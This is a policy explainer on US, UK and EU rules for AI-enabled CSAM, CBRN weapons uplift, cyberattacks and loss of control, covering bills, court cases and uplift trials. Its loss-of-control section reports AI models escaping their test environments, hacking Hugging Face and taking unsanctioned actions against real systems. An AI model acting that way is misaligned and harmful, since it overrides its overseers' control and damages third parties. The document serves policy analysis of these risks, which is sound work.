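# Enforceable national rules for the gravest AI harms: child abuse material, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control

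## Which harms are at issue, and what makes a rule proactive and enforceable

Some lawmakers, companies and campaigners consider certain AI harms grave enough to warrant strong national oversight. Four come up repeatedly and are the high-priority harms in this debate: child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made or altered with AI; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user.

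Most of the existing and proposed rules apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier AI, and most of the federal texts are bills, drafts or statements of principle. Anyone comparing them needs to know which harms each one covers, whether its duties begin before or after the harm, and whether anyone could force a developer to comply.

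### The four harms

CSAM is sexual imagery of children, including pictures that AI creates and ordinary photographs that it alters, as when a teenager uses an app to remove the clothes from a classmate in a holiday photo. Safety teams have traditionally found such material by matching images against databases of known abuse images, which don't contain newly generated pictures. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes one response, a classifier that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. It examines an image's visual characteristics and indicates whether AI may have generated it.

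With CBRN weapons the concern is uplift, the ability a model adds to what a person could do without it. A model gives uplift if it works out why a would-be poisoner's preparation keeps failing when no published source would help him, but not if it only recites a chemistry textbook. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to put frontier models under federal oversight, builds this comparison into its definition. It covers only assistance that "is not publicly available" and excludes information available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, has a slightly different test. The model must provide "expert-level assistance", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

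A cyberattack can involve AI in two ways. A criminal might use a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it. Or an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, might conduct the whole intrusion itself. The FRONTIER Act has a clause for each. The danger became concrete for US officials in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the administration's greater concern about frontier safety to that release.

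Loss of control does not require a criminal. In 2026 several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. This was not the only such episode. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts published in July by two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Over ten evaluation runs, the institute alone recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The Hugging Face break-in was also a cyberattack, so one event can fall under two of the four headings.

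### Which proposals name which harms

Seven texts show how far drafters agree on the list of harms. SB 53 is law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The other five are proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for a federal law. Anthropic has taken a draft bill to lawmakers, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of its contents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) contains six principles that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior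 Democrat, published in October. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, makes recommendations to Congress.

| Text | CSAM | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Serious crime by an unsupervised model |
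| EU Code of Practice, per CSIS | No separate category | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large-scale manipulation, violations of rights |
| OpenAI blueprint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, recursive self-improvement |
| Anthropic draft bill, per CNA | No | Biological only | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Cantwell framework | Not among its catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automated improvement of AI; separately, children's use of AI |
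| White House framework | Yes | No | No | No | Sexual exploitation and self-harm of minors, scams, unauthorized digital replicas |

Six of the seven agree on almost everything in the middle three columns, except that Anthropic's draft leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, which it says the draft bill represents. The framework concentrates on harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of frontier models in the near term.

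That June document also listed automated research and development because it could speed up or amplify the other dangers. OpenAI and Cantwell have a similar worry about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Research doesn't directly harm people, but it is on the list because of the fear that models could become more dangerous faster than people can test them.

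The White House row is nearly the reverse of the others. The document mentions frontier models in one recommendation, which is that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand the models' capabilities and any "national security considerations". It never mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It came out a month before the Mythos release, so the omission may be partly due to timing, as well as to the administration's dislike of regulation.

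### Why CSAM usually sits apart

This harm divides the texts more cleanly than any other, mostly because of how frontier bills define a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same numbers. CSIS found that all current state bills set thresholds of this type, between 50 and 100 deaths or above $1 billion.

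CSAM does not fit that pattern, because it harms children one at a time and does not damage property. Making an abusive image is also not among the conduct that the FRONTIER Act lists. The closest item is extortion by an unsupervised model, which could include blackmail with sexual images, but this would count only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

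Criminal law has no such minimum. Every instance of CSAM is a crime, and a prosecutor with a single image of a real child does not have to show a second victim. Images of wholly invented children raise constitutional questions in the United States. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also reach only models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but image generators that can produce CSAM take far fewer to train, and some run on a home computer.

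Proposals also separate child protection from other AI risks when they divide authority between the federal government and the states. The White House wants Congress to override, or preempt, state laws on AI development, but would let states enforce their bans on CSAM "even where such material is generated by AI". OpenAI would likewise have federal law displace state rules on frontier safety while states keep youth protection, and it published its ideas on child exploitation separately, in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Cantwell's principles group children with workers, apart from the catastrophic risks. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a critical reading from a libertarian think tank, compares her youth-safety ideas to federal proposals for social media, such as design mandates and bans on "harmful content".

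Developers, as well as the police, can act against CSAM. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual imagery of children. A legislature could therefore put duties on the developer before anyone makes an image, as the frontier bills do for weapons.

### Proactive and reactive rules

A duty of that sort is proactive because it applies before harm occurs, typically by requiring testing, safeguards or official approval. A reactive rule applies after harm occurs, through a damages claim or a prosecution. One statute can contain both, for example by requiring a developer to test for CBRN uplift and letting victims sue if the tests miss something. Incident reporting falls between the two. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" even if nobody gets hurt, so the duty to report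 begins after a failure but possibly well before a disaster.

Reactive rules can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to avoid one. Much of the argument over frontier AI is about whether that expectation is strong enough to make companies careful.

Outside the United States and China, most governments have so far relied on rules about how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions on what people do with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, "so enforcement waits on harm", they write. Their results also show that a proactive rule may not be binding. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation,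 prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

### Shavell's argument about liability and regulation

The standard account of when to regulate in advance comes from the economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell compared liability, which lets victims sue but leaves the firm to decide how careful to be, with safety regulation, in which the state decides what precautions the firm must take and enforces them whether or not an accident follows. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

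Knowledge usually favors liability in Shavell's account, because a firm tends to understand its own activity better than an official does. Frontier developers know their models best, but they may not know the most about the harm. OpenAI writes that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in CBRN defense that no private company can replicate. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate Commerce Committee aide said that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon may need national security expertise, while private testers may be well placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. This first factor therefore supports government involvement more strongly for weapons than for loss of control.

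Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only on harms that happen, whereas a regulator has to look at every firm, including the careful ones. This advantage is smaller for frontier models than for restaurants, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

The other two factors support regulation. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes will ignore the part it cannot pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, its developer has $2 billion in assets, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent an average of $100 million in harm a year, but the developer would save at most $20 million a year in expected damages, so liability alone would not give it enough financial reason to take the precaution.

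- The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. The precaution costs half that, so society is better off with it.
- The most that the firm can lose is its $2 billion. Its expected liability is 1% of that, or $20 million a year.
- A firm that looks only at its own costs compares $20 million with $50 million and skips the precaution.

Liability alone does not lead the firm to take the precaution here, even if every victim sues and every court rules correctly. The firm would need $5 billion in assets to break even on taking it.

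Liability also deters less when some lawsuits fail. A firm with the full $10 billion, but only a 40% chance of having to pay after a disaster, faces an expected liability of $40 million and again does nothing. Shavell's reasons why injurers escape suit include harm spread over many victims, long delays and trouble proving who caused what. All of them could apply to an engineered disease whose maker consulted a chatbot. The White House framework could weaken deterrence further, since it would stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If courts took that to include damages claims, a developer could escape state-law liability for much of the misuse the frontier bills address.

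How well the example applies to real companies depends on how large the harm is relative to their assets. The largest technology firms could pay $10 billion, but no firm could pay for a pandemic. The FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers cover a company once it has spent $1 billion on AI and earned just over $50 million in revenue in three years. Such a company might well be unable to pay for the smallest property loss that the bill treats as catastrophic.

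The 1% figure is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of an event that has never happened. An official who estimated it at 0.1% would calculate an expected harm of only $10 million and, on that estimate, would be right not to require the precaution. Regulation removes the problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but it relies much more on the regulator's own estimate of the risk. Compulsory insurance might reduce that reliance, since an insurer liable for the full $10 billion would have its own money at stake in the estimate. But a duty to insure applies before any harm occurs, so it is itself a proactive rule. Shavell favored using liability and regulation together, so that each could cover gaps in the other.

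### Five questions about enforceability

If a legislature ordered the firm in the example to take the $50 million precaution, the order would achieve little unless someone could enforce it. Five questions show whether a rule is enforceable, and they apply equally to a criminal ban, a testing requirement or a licensing system.

1. What triggers the duty? It might be the computing power behind a model, the developer's revenue, a dangerous capability that turns up in tests, an incident, or one forbidden act. Computing power is easy to measure but dates quickly. Anthropic would set the line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, together with a revenue or spending test, and expects that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall further.

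2. Who sets the standard? In the lightest systems the developer does, by writing a safety framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Left to write its own rules, the firm in the example would have every reason to leave the $50 million precaution out of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accordingly opens its list of minimum conditions for a federal law, in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, with standards that developers alone do not set.

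3. Who checks? The candidates are the developer, a private assessor and the government. Where the developer picks the assessor, it has an incentive to pick a lenient one, a problem that Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

4. Who can stop a model? A body that finds a dangerous flaw may have no power to do anything about it, and Schwab and colleagues found that this was true of almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions. Some texts leave the point open. The Cato Institute notes that Cantwell's introduction would hold back covered models until they pass an independent audit, while her section on audits does not explicitly make one a condition of launch.

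5. What does a violation cost? Cantwell's principles do not settle this either; the committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal and would emerge in negotiation. The example gives a sense of the amounts. By skipping the precaution the firm saves $50 million a year and takes on $20 million in expected liability, which leaves it $30 million ahead. If inspectors always catch the omission, a yearly fine above $30 million changes its mind. If they catch it half the time, the fine has to exceed $60 million. The firm could pay either amount out of its $2 billion, whereas it could never have paid the $10 billion.

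## AI-generated child sexual abuse material: a criminal ban and its limits

Federal prosecutors can already use existing statutes to charge someone who uses an image generator to make sexual images of children. These statutes apply to everyone, whatever the size of the model or the company behind it. But nearly all of that law applies only once an image exists. Measures that could apply earlier are mostly voluntary, not yet in force, or stuck in committee.

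### What the statutes cover

The child pornography statutes ban depictions of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Their definition includes ordinary photographs, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from a photograph of a real minor.

Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, an obscenity statute, covers drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images. Prosecutors need not show that the child exists, but they generally must show that the image is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries five to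 twenty years in prison for a first offense.

Prosecutors need the obscenity statute because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision. Congress had banned images that merely appeared to show a minor, and the Court struck down that ban. It had previously allowed bans on child pornography, even where it was not obscene, because making it abuses a child, but an image made without a child has no such victim. The Court rejected the government's arguments that offenders use virtual images to groom children, that the images encourage abuse, and that convincing fakes would make it harder to prosecute people for real photographs. It left alone the ban on altered pictures of real children, and Congress passed section 1466A the following year.

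| Image | Must prosecutors prove obscenity? | Is possession at home a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | No | Yes, under *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) |
| Picture of a real child, altered with AI | No | Yes under the statute; the Supreme Court has not ruled on it |
| Realistic image of an invented child | In practice, yes | Not in the Seventh Circuit, since August 2026 |

### *United States v. Anderegg*

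The last cell of the table comes from a Wisconsin case. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. According to the government, he had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and produced hundreds of images of prepubescent children. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) records that prosecutors concede the images do not show any actual child. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor.

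The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on August 25, 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin affirmed. The court started from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court made an exception for CSAM that depicts real children. The government wanted the same exception for virtual images, but its arguments were largely those the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The appeals judges wrote that they had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but no power to redraw them.

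Two of them, John Lee and Joshua Kolar, also wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision, according to El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*. In 2002, the Court had no reason to consider that an image generator might have been trained on photographs of real abuse. Pictures from such a generator would arguably have real victims. The record in Anderegg's case did not let the judges decide whether the generator he used had been trained on such photographs.

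The ruling's protection is narrow. The production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg are still pending. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal scholar cited by El Espectador, points out that people can still face prosecution for making such images, downloading them from someone else or taking them out of the house. In a case reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the neighboring Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. Anyone who has an AI-generated image at home either made it or got it from somewhere, so prosecutors lose a convenient charge more often than a whole case. If they can prove only that the image was in the home, they lose the whole case.

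The decision binds federal trial courts in its three states unless the Supreme Court or the full Seventh Circuit overturns it.

### After the image exists

Hundreds of images existed, and a child had received at least one, before Meta's report led to a search warrant. It is normal for the images to exist before a search begins. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but does not require them to look for it. The Justice Department's *Jury convicts Springfield man* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused minors. Investigators had found the images on his computer.

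Long prison sentences presumably deter some people, but the material is still spreading, at least by the count of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so much of the change was a shift from still images to video. These figures include only what analysts found, and nobody knows how much they missed.

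Children are reporting more suspected faked sexual imagery to a British helpline that the IWF runs with the counseling service Childline. The helpline received 420 such reports from under-18s in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery* (2026), a notice from an English child-protection board, adds that 268 reports of suspected fakes involved confirmed CSAM.

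The best-known episode involved a mainstream product, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and some of those people were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced blocks on edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

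Regulators reacted within weeks, but the pictures had already circulated. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in January the British communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation. Many of the pictures may fall outside the federal statutes, since a child in a bikini is not necessarily engaging in "sexually explicit conduct", however degrading the picture is.

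### The 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers some of those images. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI forgeries, and has special provisions for minors. It also requires platforms to let people request removal and to take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request.

Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. That month it sent reminders to fifteen large platforms and warned a dozen companies offering "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a person in a photograph. In announcing the warnings, the FTC (2026) put the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored a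 thousand could owe $53 million. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the criminal part of the Act, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

In September the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far.

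The Act's removal duty does not stop companies from offering nudify tools. The FTC warned the nudify companies that their sites seemed to have no process for requesting removal, but a site that added one and honored requests on time would meet the duty. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies of a reported image, but an image generator can easily produce a slightly different one, and Orrick finds it unclear what "reasonable efforts" means. The duty begins with a request from the person depicted or someone acting for them, so nobody can make that request for an image of an invented child.

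### Screening the training data

An earlier opportunity to act comes when a developer collects pictures to train a model. The judges' question about what image generators learn from has a factual basis. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

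Looking at the images could have been illegal, so Thiel picked out suspicious entries with automated scores and had them compared with databases of known abuse images. Child-protection organizations checked the results. He counted 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM, and the outside checks confirmed 1,008. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

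The 3,226 entries are roughly one in every 1.8 million, and it is hard to say how much they affected what any model could generate. There were still good reasons to remove them, because each linked to what may have been a record of a crime against a real child, and every developer who downloaded the images risked possessing that record.

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, proposed a federal bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets that automated tools collect from the web. Developers and data collectors that followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over the screening itself, unless they acted with gross negligence or worse.

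So the bill gives companies an incentive to screen their data but does not penalize them for refusing. The incentive may still help, because companies that search their own data for CSAM take on legal risks that they seem to avoid by not searching. The bill has not moved since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to wtfvote.us' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page last updated in June. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

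Even if screening removed all abuse material from the training data, a model could learn what naked adults look like from lawful pornography and what children look like from lawful family photographs, and it may be able to combine the two. Testing the model is the only way to find out whether it can.

### The testing problem

For most dangerous abilities, the obvious test is to ask the model for the forbidden thing. With CSAM, if the model complies, the test produces an illegal image. The tester has then knowingly made it, and possibly stored it and shown it to colleagues. Section 1466A has no exception for good motives. Its one relevant defense applies to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. The defense does not cover production, and a serious test involves thousands of attempts, which could produce more images than the defense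 allows.

Developers can work around this to some extent. They can check whether a model refuses a request without letting it complete an image, or test separately whether it draws explicit pictures of adults and realistic pictures of children, then infer whether it could combine the two. But a refusal test is weak evidence of what a model would do for someone who has downloaded it and removed the filter. The inference from separate abilities is also uncertain, and a developer could use it to justify either more caution or less.

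Britain has the same problem and has legislated on it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing". The resulting law, which received royal assent in April 2026, lets a minister authorize people to test whether a technology can create prohibited material and gives them a defense to the offenses they would otherwise commit. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which announced the plan, lists AI developers and charities such as the IWF among the expected testers.

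The power to create this defense has been in force since June 29, 2026, but a tester is protected only once ministers have made detailed regulations and then authorized that tester. Parliament must approve the regulations under the procedure described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

The provision also permits testing without requiring it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may never apply. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for a mandatory safety-by-design standard, with governments setting the terms, and for independent auditing before and after release.

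The PROACTIV bill is a poor substitute for the British defense. It covers the data used to train a model but not the images the model generates, and it protects developers only from lawsuits. Because it leaves criminal law unchanged, a developer who followed the framework exactly would still risk prosecution for the most direct test of the finished model. An American equivalent of the British defense would have to change criminal law and stop offenders from claiming to be testers. Britain addresses this by requiring authorization in advance, which is slower than a general research exemption but much harder to abuse.

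### Banning the tools

Offenders often take an ordinary model that a developer has released and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child. Some sell the resulting models. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a single web page linking to such models for 128 named victims of abuse.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything, including a program, file or online service, that is made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Company directors who consent to the offense also commit it. People who had no cause to suspect what they possessed or supplied have a defense, as do internet providers that promptly remove a generator once they know about it. The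 police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have their own defenses. Anyone else who wants to study one of these generators will need the minister's authorization.

This rule is strictly proactive, because the police could arrest someone for owning the tool before it had produced a picture. It is also deliberately narrow. According to the factsheet, the offense is aimed at people who optimize models for abuse and will not criminalize developers. A company does not commit it by releasing a general-purpose model that anyone could quickly adapt for abuse. As of late July 2026, the offense for England and Wales was not in force. Under the Act's commencement rules, the government chooses when it takes effect.

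US federal law has no offense aimed at such tools. Minnesota has tried something similar for nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional. It is hard to define a forbidden tool without also covering ordinary photo-editing software. The British offense avoids much of this problem because it depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. A prosecutor then has to prove that purpose, which is easy for a model trained on abuse images and much harder for an app that will undress anyone.

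### What the White House wants from Congress

The White House's March 2026 framework deals with children mostly as users of AI. Under its proposals to Congress, AI services that minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework also recommends commercially reasonable, privacy-protecting age checks, such as a parent's confirmation, and parental controls over screen time, content and privacy settings. But it advises against vague content standards and open-ended liability.

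These measures would do little about an adult running a modified model on a laptop, as Anderegg allegedly did. The recommendations on children also do not include screening of training data or a legal defense for testers.

The framework would spare state bans on CSAM from preemption through a wider exception for "generally applicable" laws that protect children. The FRONTIER Act also exempts laws protecting minors. Minnesota's law is a harder case under the White House wording than an ordinary CSAM ban. It protects children among others but targets one kind of technology, so a court could reasonably decide that it is not generally applicable. States could then still punish people for the images, but federal law might stop them from banning the tools.

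## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: testing models and screening DNA orders

The most direct test of whether a model can produce CSAM creates the illegal material itself, but a model that helps with a weapon produces only text, so developers can and do ask it dangerous questions. It is harder to judge how much the answers would help an attacker, who would still have to get materials and do physical work at which beginners mostly fail. Measuring CBRN uplift therefore means testing people who use the model, as well as the model.

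### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually someone with a little scientific training, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless tasks, which stand in for steps toward a weapon, such as laboratory work or writing a plan that nobody carries out. Experts grade the results without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift.

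The internet-only group serves the same purpose as the FRONTIER Act's exclusion of publicly available information, and including it can change the result completely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, run mostly by Amazon staff, in which 527 people with limited training wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some without. The researchers fixed their criteria beforehand. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when participants used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

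| Type of weapon | Share of model instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

If the developer had graded only the model's answers, it would have found expert-level instruction for all four types of weapon. When it compared the model with what people managed using a search engine, the model made a material difference only for radiological weapons. The developer then trained the model against radiological misuse, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer made a material difference.

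Nobody built anything in this study, so the scores are experts' estimates of whether a plan would work.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what novices could do in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without a teacher on five harmless tasks that together model the work of making a virus.

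The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval implies a success rate with the models of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The result is therefore compatible with the models lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

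The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these users.

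### What the trial cannot show about later models

The participants used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3; GPT-5 became available when the trial was more than half over. Later models are much better, at least at helping people write protocols. In a trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, people wrote a virology protocol, and graders counted the errors that would have made it fail. People with only the internet averaged 11.6 such errors, compared with 6.5 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for those using Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026.

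Laboratory work requires manual skill, which a better protocol does not provide. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching it. This obstacle may shrink as people get better at using models and as laboratories automate more of the work. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder than their trial. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

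Such evidence would be hard to keep current. The trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. Between September 1 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic alone released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Requiring a full laboratory trial before each release would slow developers greatly, but if the law accepted old trials, developers could rely on evidence about weaker models. In practice, developers use quicker tests and judgment where they lack current trial results.

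### How Anthropic turns evidence into thresholds

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines both in full.

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model has this capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential.
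- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model has this capability if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, so it treats its strongest models as if they do and applies the matching protections. Classifiers check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, and the company controls who gets exemptions. It also offers outsiders a bounty for finding ways around the classifiers and uses security measures to protect the model from theft.

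The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. The company treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It still got the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

Those weaknesses appeared mostly in work with human experts. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.22. But biology experts who developed catastrophic scenarios with it gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that few people in the world could offer. Reviewers found guessed figures and errors of scale, and noticed that users who could not challenge the model tended to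 keep its mistakes in their work.

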